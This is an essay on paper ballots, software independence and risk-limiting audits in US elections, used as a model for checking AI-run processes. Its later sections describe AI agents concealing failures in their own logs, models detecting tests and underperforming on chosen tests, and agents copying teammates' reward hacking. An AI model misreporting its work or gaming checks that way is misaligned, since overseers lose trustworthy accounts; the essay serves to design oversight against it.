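# Paper ballots and risk-limiting audits as a model for checking AI-run processes

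## Why elections keep paper beside the software

Most voters in the United States mark a paper ballot, which a scanner reads and counts. The scanner's software can have bugs, and someone could tamper with it, so election officials keep the paper. After the election, people compare some of the ballots with the reported result, which lets them check it without trusting the software. In the strictest version of this check, the risk-limiting audit, people read randomly chosen ballots and continue until they have read all of them if necessary. The audit's rules guarantee a minimum chance of correcting the result if the reported winner did not win.

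That last feature also matters outside elections. AI systems now make decisions, carry them out and write the reports on the results. The people who rely on those reports are in roughly the same position as American voters were when many counties counted votes on paperless machines.

### Machines with nothing to recount

Paperless voting spread because trouble with older ballots in Florida's 2000 presidential count led Congress to pass the Help America Vote Act in 2002. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, states could use the federal grants that followed to replace punch cards and levers with electronic machines. Many places bought direct-recording electronic machines, touchscreen computers that store each vote in their own memory. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Georgia used paperless machines from 2002 to 2019.

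On such a machine, the voter touches a name and the program records a choice in memory and on a removable card. When voting closes, the program adds up the choices it recorded. The voter can see the screen but not what was stored. If the loser asks for a recount, officials can have the machine add up the same stored choices again. If the program stored a vote for Baker when the voter touched Adams, the recount will contain the same error as the first count.

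In November 2004, an electronic voting system in Carteret County, North Carolina, lost 4,438 votes. CITP Blog's *Lack of Paper Trail Ruins North Carolina Election* includes a county commissioner-elect's account of what the manufacturer said: "these votes are not missing. They're lost." More votes were lost than the apparent margin in a statewide race, according to the Joint Select Committee on Electronic Voting Systems' *Interim Report to the 2005 General Assembly of North Carolina* (2005). Most members of the State Board of Elections thought that letting those 4,438 people vote again would legally be a new election, which would have to be held statewide, and the board could not get the four out of five votes needed to call one.

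Officials in Carteret County knew that votes had been lost, but two years later nobody in Sarasota County, Florida, could tell whether any had been. In a race for a seat in Congress, 18,412 of the county's 142,532 ballots, or 12.9 percent, showed no vote for either candidate, compared with 2 to 6 percent in the district's other counties. Vern Buchanan won the district by 369 votes over Christine Jennings, who had led in Sarasota. If Sarasota's rate had been 2.5 percent, and the extra votes had split the way the county's recorded votes did, Jennings would have gained about 800 votes on Buchanan, more than twice the margin. This calculation is not evidence that the machines dropped votes. Facing South's *Questions linger following GAO report on contested Fla. congressional race* (2008) noted that the machines had left no paper trail.

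Fifteen months after the vote, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported its tests of the machines to a House task force. *Results of GAO's Testing of Voting Systems Used in Sarasota County* (Barkakati, 2008) describes three tests. Investigators confirmed that the built-in program on 115 of the 1,499 machines matched the version Florida had certified. They cast test ballots in 112 different ways on ten machines, and they voted on two machines whose touchscreens they had deliberately misaligned. They found no fault. Barkakati, GAO's acting chief technologist, judged the machines an unlikely cause and suggested that voters may have skipped the race on purpose or been confused by something about the on-screen ballot. But Barkakati cautioned that "absolute assurance is impossible to achieve", because nobody could recreate the conditions of the election.

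### Why testing could not settle a result

More testing would not have settled the Sarasota case, for reasons that apply beyond Sarasota. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, who worked at NIST, the federal standards institute, reviewed the usual safeguards in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006). In certification, a laboratory examines and approves the code, and officials can later confirm that a machine runs the approved version. But that version may still contain errors. The 115 matching machines in Sarasota are weak evidence for the same reason, since a bug in the certified program would have been on every one of them.

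Another safeguard is parallel testing, in which officials set some machines aside and cast known votes on them to see whether the totals come out right. Rivest and Wack mention a system, evidently the one that failed in Carteret County, that held 3,000 votes when buyers expected it to hold 10,000. A tester would have had to cast thousands of votes to notice. When parallel testing does find a fault, officials still don't know whether it changed the outcome, and their only remedy is to rerun the election. A worse problem, which Rivest (2008) raised in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, is that the method assumes malicious code gets no signal telling it whether it is in a test or a real election.

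In 2008 Rivest considered it effectively impossible to get a mathematical proof that a voting program is correct at the prices election offices could pay. Rivest and Virza, in *Software Independence Revisited*, later allowed that skilled people could in principle produce one. But they noted that somebody would also have to show that the hardware is running the proved program and nothing else that could interfere, a problem that cheaper proofs would not solve.

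So the country slowly went back to paper. In 2005, North Carolina's committee recommended that every voting system produce a paper ballot, with a hand count of a sample in each county. Florida passed a law in 2007 that generally required scanners and paper. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) describes how security problems with paperless machines led many other places to return to paper. Even so, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, estimated that almost a quarter of Election Day voters in 2016 used machines that kept no paper record. Congress then gave states $380 million in 2018 and $425 million in 2020 for election security.

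For 2026, Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts hand-marked paper at 69 percent, ballot-marking devices (touchscreen computers that print the voter's choices on paper) at 27 percent and paperless machines at 4 percent. Louisiana is the last state to use paperless machines statewide on Election Day. Counts of the remaining paperless equipment differ slightly. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025) found some in 80 jurisdictions across three states in 2024, while Votebeat (2025) listed counties in Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana in addition to Louisiana.

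Elections keep paper beside the software because paperless machines left the same evidence whether the count was honest or crooked. This safeguard was not a response to a proven theft. *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) reports no credible evidence that anyone has exploited flaws in voting systems to change a result.

### Software independence

Rivest and Wack named the property those machines lacked. They call a voting system software-independent when "an undetected change or error in its software", whatever the cause, "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". Researchers have since formalized the idea.

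"Undetected" refers to faults nobody has found. Rivest later put the word in brackets because people can deal with known faults by other means. "Change or error" covers both sabotage and accidental bugs. "Outcome" means who won, so a scanner that misreads forty ballots in a landslide does not change the outcome.

Software independence means that a software fault cannot cause an undetectably wrong result, one that a check would fail to reveal. A county that locks away its paper ballots and never examines them still has a software-independent system, even though a wrong result there could go undetected. Rivest accepts that the label holds even where the law waives audits for margins above 10 percent, though he would audit anyway. The property makes a check possible, but somebody still has to carry it out. Rivest and Virza express this with a formula borrowed from Philip Stark, the statistician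 who developed a method for auditing paper ballots, and the computer scientist David Wagner: "evidence = auditability + auditing". Bernhard and colleagues wrote of the 2016 election that "the paper trail is not worth the paper it's printed on". About three quarters of Americans voted on systems with a paper record that year, but no state had adequate rules for keeping that record safe.

Rivest proposes a thought experiment to test whether an adversary who can secretly replace all the software in a voting system could change who wins without fear of detection. The adversary could do this with the Sarasota machines, but not with hand-marked ballots and a scanner, because people would discover the mismatch as soon as they read the ballots. The test also covers ordinary bugs that the developers and the certification laboratory missed.

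A software-independent system is *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong outcome caused by the software without rerunning the election. Rivest and Wack illustrate the difference with a touchscreen machine that has a printer attached. The same machine can be strongly software-independent in one place and only weakly so in another, depending on whether its printouts meet the requirements for an official ballot. If they do, officials can count them and declare the right winner, but if they serve only to show that something went wrong, voters have to vote again.

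The idea has since become part of the federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, which require new systems to be software-independent, according to the MIT Election Lab. The Election Assistance Commission is responsible for the guidelines. Verified Voting, a nonprofit that tracks voting equipment, reported that President Trump removed the commission's remaining members in July 2026.

Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Verifying the system means showing that the program behaves correctly on every ballot layout, machine and sequence of touches that might come up. Verifying the result is a far smaller job, because people have to read ballots from just one election that is already over. They have to do this after every election, since a clean audit in November is no evidence about the count the following spring.

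### What a risk-limiting audit promises

A risk-limiting audit checks randomly chosen paper ballots and, if the reported outcome is wrong, has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting it. The risk limit is the largest chance, fixed in advance, that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand. Bernhard and colleagues also require that the audit never overturn a correct outcome.

The simplest example of a risk-limiting audit is a silly one. A scanner reports that Adams beat Baker in a town with 10,000 paper ballots. In front of observers, an official rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on zero, the audit ends and Adams keeps the win. Otherwise, people count all 10,000 ballots by hand, and their count decides the winner. If Baker really won, the town finds out nine times in ten, so the risk limit is 10 percent. If Adams really won, a hand count would confirm it.

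This procedure fully meets the definition (Bernhard and colleagues call their version "trivial"), but it is wasteful because the town counts every ballot nine times in ten. A real audit is designed to keep the same guarantee while reading far fewer ballots when the reported winner did win. People draw ballots at random and stop once a statistical test gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner. If it never does, they go on to count every ballot by hand.

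A ten percent risk limit means that if a reported result is wrong, the audit has at most a ten percent chance of missing the error. It does not mean that one audited result in ten is wrong. If wrong results are rare to begin with, wrong results that survive an audit are even rarer.

The guarantee is also limited. It covers who won but not the exact totals, so an audit can properly end with the scanner's count off by some dozens of votes. It does not cover whether the people who voted were eligible, which is checked at registration and at the check-in desk. Rivest points out that if the list of who has voted is electronic and has no paper record of its own, officials again have to trust software, this time for how many ballots there should be. The audit also defines the "correct" outcome as whatever a full hand count of the paper would show, so if somebody has swapped a box of ballots, even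 a flawless audit can confirm the wrong winner. Bernhard and colleagues therefore want a compliance audit beforehand to check that the paper record is complete and that officials kept it intact.

As of August 2026, seven states required risk-limiting audits, according to the MIT Election Lab. Thirty-six required an older type of audit, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the chance that a wrong outcome will stand.

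### When the AI writes the account

In an AI-run process, AI systems both make the decisions and report on how the process went. For example, a company might let AI agents settle refund requests and log their reasons, then have another AI system turn the logs into a weekly report that puts compliance with company policy at 97 percent. If an agent has misunderstood the policy, it will log its mistakes as correct decisions, and they will be counted in the 97 percent. If it conceals its failures, the log won't show them. In both cases, a manager who rechecks the log is relying on a record affected by the same fault, as in a recount on a paperless voting machine, which could only reread the machine's own record. A second AI reviewer helps little if it reads only what the first one wrote.

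Testing the agent beforehand has the same problem as parallel testing, but worse. Malicious code in a voting machine might need a signal to know it was being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) collects findings that AI models can often tell without one. In one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.83 at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Humans scored 0.92. The paper also cites research showing that people can prompt or train models to do badly on chosen tests, and that training on human ratings can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them.

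These findings concern tests and ratings, so any conclusion about how often working agents misreport their own work is an inference. But the argument holds even if misreporting is rare. The Sarasota machines were probably fine, yet it took more than a year to reach even that uncertain conclusion.

Konrad and colleagues reach a conclusion about AI that is close to Rivest's maxim. They call it a fallacy to require that people understand a model's internals before anyone may use it in medicine, credit, hiring or the courts, though they accept such understanding as useful evidence. One of their reasons is that AI's ability is uneven. In a field experiment, AI helped consultants on many tasks, but on one complex problem those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Konrad and colleagues therefore argue that permission should apply to a particular use rather than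 to a model in general. They also observe that societies let surgeons operate without a theory of the surgeon's mind, relying on examinations, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They would allow an AI use only if it has a defined scope, outputs that outsiders can check, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way to appeal, and set triggers for withdrawal.

Konrad and colleagues do agree with Rivest, who also declined to count the program's own code as evidence about the outcome because it is too hard to evaluate. But they approve a kind of use, whereas the maxim is about one finished result, and an approved refund agent can still make many mistakes in a given month. Some of the evidence they accept, such as trial runs and deliberate attempts to make the model fail, is what Rivest would call verifying the voting system. Their scheme records only whether each safeguard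 is present, so it has nothing like a risk limit.

They also concede that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to spot deceptive aims. An election auditor would not have to concede this, because the harm in an election is a wrong winner, which a hand count can catch and put right whether a bug or a plot produced it. An AI system with hidden aims might do harm for which verifying results is not enough, either because the harm never shows up in the audited outcome or because no later count can undo it.

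For the large remainder, where the worry is that the work was bad and the report hid it, the election system is worth taking apart. Nobody appears to have published a transfer of the whole of it to AI, so each step needs its own argument. An election also comes with its question ready-made. An AI-run process has an outcome to check only after someone states a standard, say that at least 95 percent of refunds followed the policy. With that in place, there are six working parts to find counterparts for:

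1. An independent record, meaning a record of the facts that the software under review did not write and cannot alter. In elections this is the paper ballot.
2. People who look at it. Voters check their ballots before casting them, and auditors read them afterwards.
3. Custody, a complete list and a random draw. Officials guard the ballots and keep a ballot manifest, a list of how many there are and where each stack is, made without relying on the vote-counting system. Nobody can predict which ballots the auditors will pull.
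4. The statistical test that tells auditors when they may stop.
5. The machine's own claims. If a scanner commits in advance to its reading of each ballot, people can compare those readings with the paper and get by with a much smaller sample, without ever taking the scanner's word.
6. Correction. When the sample does not bear out the reported winner, people count everything, and their count has to have the legal force to replace the machine's.

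## Which records are independent of the machine

An audit compares the machine's result with another record, so it matters where that record came from. It helps to ask who or what made the record, what faulty software could have changed in it, and what evidence of the change would remain for somebody to find. American elections produce several kinds of record, and only the ballot that a voter marks with a pen comes directly from a person.

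| Record | Who or what makes it | What faulty software could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-marked paper ballot | The voter | The count, but not the marks | The marks |
| Printed paper trail on a touchscreen machine | The machine, while the voter watches | The stored vote, the printout or both | A correct printout if only the stored vote is wrong; otherwise at most a voter's complaint |
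| Ballot-marking device printout, words only | The device | The printed words | At most a voter's complaint |
| Ballot-marking device printout with a QR code | The device | The code, the words or both | Correct words if only the code is wrong; otherwise at most a voter's complaint |
| Scanned ballot image | The scanner | The image and the count together | The paper, if officials kept it |
| Electronic logs and vote records | The voting system | Everything in them | Nothing, without some other record |

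### Marks, printouts and codes

A pen mark stays where the voter made it, even if a scanner misreads it. Hand-marked ballots are also usually clear. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) cites Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, where officials found about one vote in 10,000 too ambiguous to interpret. The scanners agreed with the hand recount to within 0.01 percent.

A printout is different because software decides what goes on it. Suppose a voter selects Baker and the device prints Adams. The scanner counts a vote for Adams, and so does anyone who later reads the paper, so all the records agree on the wrong vote. Only the voter could have caught the error before casting the ballot, and few voters check closely. Some devices are worse because they print and scan along the same paper path. Appel and Stark point out that hacked software in such a device could add votes after the voter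 last sees the ballot.

Many ballot-marking devices print each vote twice, once in words and once in a QR code, which the scanner counts but people can't read. If a voter chooses Baker, cheating software could print "Baker" in words and put Adams in the code. A hand count of the words would reveal this fraud because it wouldn't match the scanner's count. If the software puts Adams in both places, the counts match and the hand count can't catch the fraud. Banning the codes would force cheating software to print the wrong name in words, where a careful voter might see it. That would help, but it would do nothing about the fraud that a hand count can't catch.

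Scanners also save a picture of each ballot and a cast vote record, the scanner's electronic reading of that ballot. Like the machine's event logs, these records are useful for tracing accidents but are poor evidence against the machine that wrote them. Appel and Stark compare relying on them to "asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty".

### Independent with respect to what

Rivest and Wack's definition of software independence depends on the word "undetectable", but it doesn't specify who does the detecting or how. In *A Declaration of Software Independence*, Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) formalized the definition and found that a voting system is software-independent only in combination with a stated set of audits.

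They write the system as P[S]. S is the software that records votes, works out the winner and reports it, and nobody wants to have to rely on it. P is everything around S, including the hardware, the procedures and the poll workers, and the definition assumes that all of this works as it should. Now let an adversary swap S for any other program S′. In one version of the definition, the system is software-independent if there is an available audit *a* for which the following holds, whatever the votes were:

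For every S′ and every run E′ of P[S′], either result(E′) could have come from P[S], or Pr(*a* rejects E′) > p₀.

Either the altered software gives a result that the correct software could also have given, or the audit's chance of flagging a problem is greater than some minimum, p₀.

The label therefore depends on law and money as well as engineering. The set excludes any audit that is illegal or that nobody can afford. If officials keep only the paper, the set can't include an examination of the machines' hard disks. The label can also change over time, since a new forensic method could detect a fault that used to leave no usable trace. Jamroga and colleagues compare this to the arrival of DNA tests in criminal cases.

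Whether a system counts as software-independent also depends on what the definition assumes can be trusted. In one toy example, voters mark paper ballots, scan them and drop them in a box. A trusted official, working alone, then counts the paper ballots and raises the alarm if the total differs from the scanner's. This system is software-independent because the definition assumes that the official is honest. If the official lied, nobody else could tell. Anyone who calls a system software-independent should therefore also list the people and things it still relies on.

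The original wording also has no penalty for false alarms, so an audit that rejected every result would pass. Jamroga and colleagues fix this with two numbers. Across all attacks the adversary could choose, ε is the largest chance that the audit rejects a right outcome, and δ is the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one. Ignoring the evidence and tossing a weighted coin would give ε + δ = 1, so a useful audit needs a sum below 1. A risk-limiting audit of well-kept, hand-marked ballots with a 10 percent risk limit has ε = 0 and δ = 0.10. If officials always counted every ballot by hand, both numbers would be zero.

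The numbers matter because a system can pass the original definition even if its audit would probably miss a changed outcome. Jamroga and colleagues imagine such a system, in which auditors inspect the scanned image of every ballot but compare only one randomly chosen image with its paper original. Suppose Baker beat Adams by 52 percent to 48. Software could make Adams the winner by altering slightly more than 2 percent of the images. The auditors would count every image and get the same false result, and the single comparison with paper would have about a 2 percent chance of exposing it.

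### Evidence that convinces other people

Appel and Stark make a different objection, that software independence doesn't account for who notices the error. A voter who touches Baker and sees Adams on the printout has detected a fault, so the fault was literally detectable, but the voter can't prove which name they touched. A poll worker can offer a fresh ballot but can't tell whether the device was hacked or the voter made a mistake or lied, and no official would rerun an election because a few voters complained.

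They therefore use two stricter terms, which they had proposed with the computer scientist Richard DeMillo. A voting system is *contestable* if it can always generate public evidence that an outcome is untrustworthy when an undetected software fault has made that outcome wrong. It is *defensible* if a correct reported outcome can always be backed by convincing public evidence, even if the software malfunctioned or somebody altered it.

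The Sarasota machines show why a voting system must be both contestable and defensible. If they dropped votes, Jennings could not prove it, so the system was not contestable. It was not defensible either, because the county could not prove that the machines had worked, even if they had. Appel and Stark judge that ballot-marking devices also fail on both counts, while hand-marked ballots pass as long as officials guard them and can show that they did. The verdict on the devices is harsh, but it follows from the definitions, because checking the printouts can show that the scanner counted them correctly but not that they match what the voters chose.

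### Cryptography in place of trusted paper

Paper ballots move trust from the software to the people who guard the ballot boxes. End-to-end verifiable voting is meant to avoid relying on either, by giving voters and the public mathematical checks they can run themselves.

Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end verifiability*, start from a town that posts every voter's name and vote on a public board. Each voter can check their own line and anybody can add up the total, but no vote is secret. So the system encrypts the votes and posts the encrypted versions beside the names. It then has to give people ways to check three things:

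1. *The encrypted vote contains the voter's choice.* The voter can have the machine encrypt as many ballots as they like and cast only one of them. They can challenge any of the others, which means that the authority decrypts it to show what was inside. The machine has to produce each encrypted ballot before it knows whether the voter will cast or challenge it, so it can't save its cheating for the ballots that count. If it cheated on one ballot in 100, and 200 voters each challenged one at random, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 87 percent.
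2. *The vote reached the board.* The voter takes home a receipt and looks for the same encrypted value on the public list.
3. *The total is right.* The authority can shuffle the encrypted votes before decrypting them, or it can add them up while they are still encrypted. Either way it publishes a mathematical proof that it changed nothing.

Jamroga and colleagues argue that a system that achieves all this is also software-independent. Their example of an official who counts in private shows that a software-independent system may not achieve all this.

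End-to-end verifiable voting has its own assumptions. Enough voters have to check, and the machine must not be able to predict which ones will. Poll workers must follow unfamiliar procedures exactly. The checks also need software, but Benaloh and colleagues point out that anyone can write a checking program, so voters can pick one from a source they trust or use several. Disputes are harder to resolve, because a voter might forge a receipt to discredit an honest election, and a voter who says the machine encrypted the wrong name will again have trouble proving it. One remedy Benaloh and colleagues suggest is casting dummy votes in public on randomly chosen machines while observers record every step.

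When they wrote, Takoma Park, Maryland, had held the only binding government election in the United States with a fully end-to-end verifiable system. Six years later, Appel and Stark still considered the paperless versions too immature for public elections. Their main worry about internet voting was that the voter's own phone or computer could encrypt a different vote from the one entered.

### Georgia's second reading of its ballots

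Georgia has most of these records. In its May 2026 primary and June runoff, more than 97 percent of ballots came from touchscreen devices that print the votes both in words and as a QR code, and the scanners counted the codes. Georgia Statutes' *Pilot program to audit paper ballots using optical character recognition* (2024) requires a further audit of the ballot images that relies on the printed words and ignores the codes.

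The state hired a company called Enhanced Voting to do this. *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's program, Enhanced Audit, worked. Counties uploaded their ballot images, cast vote records and totals. The program read each contest and choice on the touchscreen ballots using optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text, and looked for filled ovals on the hand-marked ballots. It then compared its reading of each ballot with the cast vote record. When it could not read an image, or its reading differed from the scanner's, county officials reviewed the image themselves. They reviewed 23,655 images in May and 1,149 in June.

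The audit covered about 2.1 million ballots in May and 1.1 million in June, and it confirmed the winner in all 1,785 May contests and all 91 runoffs. It also found faults. In Candler County, officials had removed a disqualified candidate from a scanner's list of choices but not from a ballot-marking device's. This misaligned the choices on 12 ballots, and the scanner could record a "Yes" on a local sales tax as a "No". The same kind of mismatch affected one ballot in Gordon County. In Fulton County, a scanner attached an earlier ballot's record to a later ballot three times, miscounting three ballots.

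The state's announcement did not mention these 16 touchscreen errors. Its headline, *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026), is accurate only for June, when all 23 discrepancies were on hand-marked ballots. Peach Pundit's *The whole story on the 23 Hand Marked Paper Ballots* objected that even those were mostly not what the headline suggested. In 15 cases, people or programs had interpreted an unusual mark differently. One came from mismatched data files. The other seven were in McDuffie County, where voters had clearly marked a candidate but the scanner recorded no vote, apparently because of a printing problem.

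In the McDuffie cases, as in Candler County, the paper was right and the machine's count was wrong, so the audit could find the error. But it could not find an error in what a touchscreen device printed on the ballot. The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reprints the full announcement, which calls the machine-marked ballots "100% accurate", but that figure measures whether the count matched the printed words. If a device had printed Adams for a voter who touched Baker, the audit would have scored the ballot as accurate.

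The audit was also weaker than having people read the paper ballots, because the scanners that produced the count also produced the images. If a scanner's software replaced the image of a Baker ballot with an image of an Adams ballot, both Enhanced Audit and a county official looking at the screen would read it as a vote for Adams. No such tampering came to light in Georgia, but accidents show that images and paper can differ. In May, the scanner saved the backs of three touchscreen ballots as blank pages although they held votes. In Murray County in June, a rescan of one ballot overwrote the image of another, so the image archive held one vote too many for one candidate for lieutenant governor and one too few for another.

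Princeton CITP's *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure* lists five places where someone could interfere. A hacked device could print the wrong vote, a hacked scanner could invent the image, an intruder could replace the image files on a county's computer, the upload might not be secure, and someone at the company could change the images or the results. Reading the paper ballots directly avoids all of these except the wrong printout. Appel and Stark add that images don't save work in a risk-limiting audit, because auditors would have to check that the images match the paper, which would mean pulling at least as many paper ballots as they would without the images.

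Enhanced Voting doesn't claim that its image audit is independent of the voting system. Wilson and colleagues note that the system does not cryptographically sign its data, so auditors have limited ways to confirm that the files they receive are genuine and complete. They call audits that use the paper ballots "essential" for software independence, and Georgia does run a separate risk-limiting audit. The image audit adds coverage because it checked every ballot in every contest, while a modest random sample of paper would very likely have missed the 12 misread ballots in Candler County.

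A 2024 Georgia law banned counting votes from QR codes after July 1, 2026, but the state did not replace its machines in time, according to Ballotpedia's *Georgia enacts legislation extending voting machine deadline, establishing automatic hand recounts*. ABC News' *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026) reported that lawmakers delayed the change until 2028, and the governor signed the delay on June 25. Lawmakers also added a hand recount for some state offices, including governor but not Congress, if the contest is one of the top two on the ballot and the margin is within half a percentage point.

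Georgia law still allowed votes to be counted from QR codes in the November 2026 election. Cobb County was testing its touchscreens for the midterms in late September. *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (Groves, 2026) reported that the State Election Board's executive director asked the federal government to prohibit counting from the codes less than two weeks before early voting opened on October 13.

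### Sorting AI-run processes by their records

The same three questions work for AI-run processes, although here the answers come from argument and not from audits that anyone has run.

An insurer might use an AI system to decide claims that people submit on signed paper forms. The claimant fills in the form before the AI sees it, and the AI can misread the form but can't change it, so the form is like a hand-marked ballot. This holds only if someone keeps the paper. If the office scans the forms, shreds them and stores the scans where the AI can edit them, it has weaker evidence than Georgia's image audit had, because Georgia still had the ballots. If the AI instead interviews claimants by phone and writes up their claims for them to approve, the write-up is like a ballot-marking device's printout. The claimant can correct it before approving it, but unless a separate system recorded the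 call, nobody can later check what the claimant said.

Other independent records come from outside the process. An AI system may be able to order a payment, but it can't rewrite the bank's ledger. An auditor who uses the bank statement should get it from the bank, not from a folder that the AI maintains. The statement can prove that $400 went to a certain account, but not that the insurer owed anybody $400. So a record has to be both independent and relevant to the standard that the process is supposed to meet.

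Physical things can serve as records too. If an AI-run laboratory keeps its blood samples in a freezer, another laboratory can retest them. If an AI system manages a warehouse, people can count the boxes. The weak point is usually the label. A robot under the AI's control might put the wrong patient's name on a tube, and a second test would then give a correct result for the wrong person. Warehouse stock also moves, so a count in March is weak evidence about a report from January.

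Some AI-run processes are like paperless voting machines because the only record is the AI's own account. A hiring agent might reject applicants and keep only its scores, or a research agent might summarise experiments without saving the raw data.

A log is good evidence of what an agent did if a separate system records every command the agent issues and the agent can't edit the record. The log doesn't establish that the agent did the right thing, and it is independent only as long as the logging system can be trusted, which it can't be if the agent also administers the servers that store the logs.

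Most real processes will have some records that are independent of the machine and some that aren't, so it makes sense to classify the facts behind each decision separately instead of giving the whole process one label. For example, the company whose agents settle refund requests might have a policy of refunding items that arrived damaged if the customer complained within 30 days. The courier's records show the delivery date, and the customer's email shows the date of the complaint and perhaps includes a photograph of the damage. An auditor with these can decide the case afresh without opening the agent's log. But if the customer described the damage in a chat and only the agent's summary survives, the auditor can't check what the customer said about the damage, which is the most important fact in the case. Neither the customer nor the company can then show whether a refusal was right. The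 company can easily fix this by storing the customer's original messages somewhere the agent can't write, which gives auditors an independent record, roughly as adding paper did for voting.

A company that did this could make the kind of declaration Jamroga and colleagues ask for. It might state that an auditor who can read the original messages and ask the courier for delivery dates can check its refund reports, provided that the courier and whoever runs the message store are honest. This claim is narrower than "our AI is auditable", but someone could test it.

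### A second AI as the check

Reading original messages takes time, and companies will want to give the job to another AI system. Election auditors use software too, and Jamroga and colleagues treat it as trustworthy because its inputs and task are public, so anyone who doubts the answer can write their own program and compare the results. This works for adding up votes, but much less well for deciding whether a customer's complaint was reasonable, because there is no exact specification to program from. Two AI models could also agree because they learned the same mistake.

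A second model may also copy the first one's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

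It is safer to give the reviewer the customer's messages and the courier's dates, and to hide the first agent's decision and reasoning until the reviewer has recorded its own. The first agent's explanation then can't sway the reviewer, though both systems could still misread the policy in the same way. An AI reviewer used this way could go through every case and pass the odd ones to a person, as Enhanced Audit did in Georgia. The compliance figure in the weekly report should still be based on people reading a random sample of the original messages.

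## Whether people check the record, and can

A printout from a ballot-marking device is good evidence of what the voter wanted only if the voter read it before casting it, because nobody else can catch a misprint. Researchers have given volunteers altered ballots and timed real voters at the polls to study how well people check their printouts.

### Experiments with altered votes

The early experiments used screens rather than paper. In *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed* (Everett, 2007), people from the Houston area voted on an electronic machine that showed their choices on a review screen at the end. In one study the software added or removed two or eight whole contests on that screen, and 17 of 53 people noticed. In the next it switched one, two or eight votes to another candidate or to no candidate, and 37 of 100 noticed. Everett told people about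 the changes in a questionnaire before asking whether they had noticed them, so the true figures may be lower.

In the vote-switching study, 95 percent of participants said they had checked their ballot somewhat or very carefully. Their answers were therefore a poor guide to who would notice the switch, but the time they spent on the review screen strongly predicted it. Everett also gave some participants a full list of candidates to vote for, and 60 percent of them noticed the switch, compared with 18 percent of those who chose for themselves.

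The experiment closest to a real election took place in 2019 at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues describe it in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* They bought used voting machines on eBay and reprogrammed them to print one wrong vote on every ballot. The ballot had 13 races from the city's 2018 election. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new type of voting machine. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and poll workers noted who told them something was wrong.

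| What the voters were given | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
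| A list of candidates and the reminder after printing | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates and the question after printing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people who walked up to it never noticed it. Speaking to voters after their ballots printed seemed to help, but the groups were small, and only the last row showed a statistically significant rise in reports. Even that result may not carry over to real elections. Bernhard and colleagues generated the list at random, and they caution that people may have checked so carefully because they were trying to follow instructions about unfamiliar candidates. Voters who bring a list of their own favourites might be less careful.

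Voters can miss a wrong vote because they don't look at the printout or because they look and don't notice the error. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured the two separately. Only 25 of their 108 participants looked at the printout, but 19 of those 25 found at least one wrong vote. Reminders raised the share who looked from 2 percent to 44 percent. Kortum and colleagues concluded that most voters don't try to detect errors, although they usually can.

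That conclusion is too optimistic about the people who look at their ballots. In Ann Arbor, 92 percent of one group looked, but only 16 percent reported the error. The Houston participants who looked had chosen to do so, all had a list to compare with, and the researchers had changed 40 percent of the votes on some of their ballots.

In a later experiment, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum, Byrne and colleagues told 64 people to find any differences between the printout and their votes, instead of letting them decide whether to check. The participants made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. Most of those contests were printed correctly, so it is fairer to count only the altered ones. There were 224 of these if the groups were equal in size, and the participants missed three.

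This impressive result shows that people can do the task under very good conditions. Participants knew there might be errors, had the list beside them, and took their time. They spent almost four minutes on a ballot with 40 contests, or between five and six seconds per contest.

### How long voters look in real elections

Real voters spend much less time checking. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47 percent of voters did not inspect their printouts. The others looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, on a ballot with 18 contests. Reading that ballot at the pace of the careful readers in Houston would have taken about a minute and 40 seconds.

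Georgia commissioned a larger study, by Haynes and Hood, when it began using ballot-marking devices statewide. On Election Day in 2020, observers timed more than 4,000 voters in 39 precincts. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which obtained the study through a records request, 20 percent of voters didn't check their ballots, 31 percent looked for less than a second, 30 percent for one to five seconds, and 19 percent for more than five seconds.

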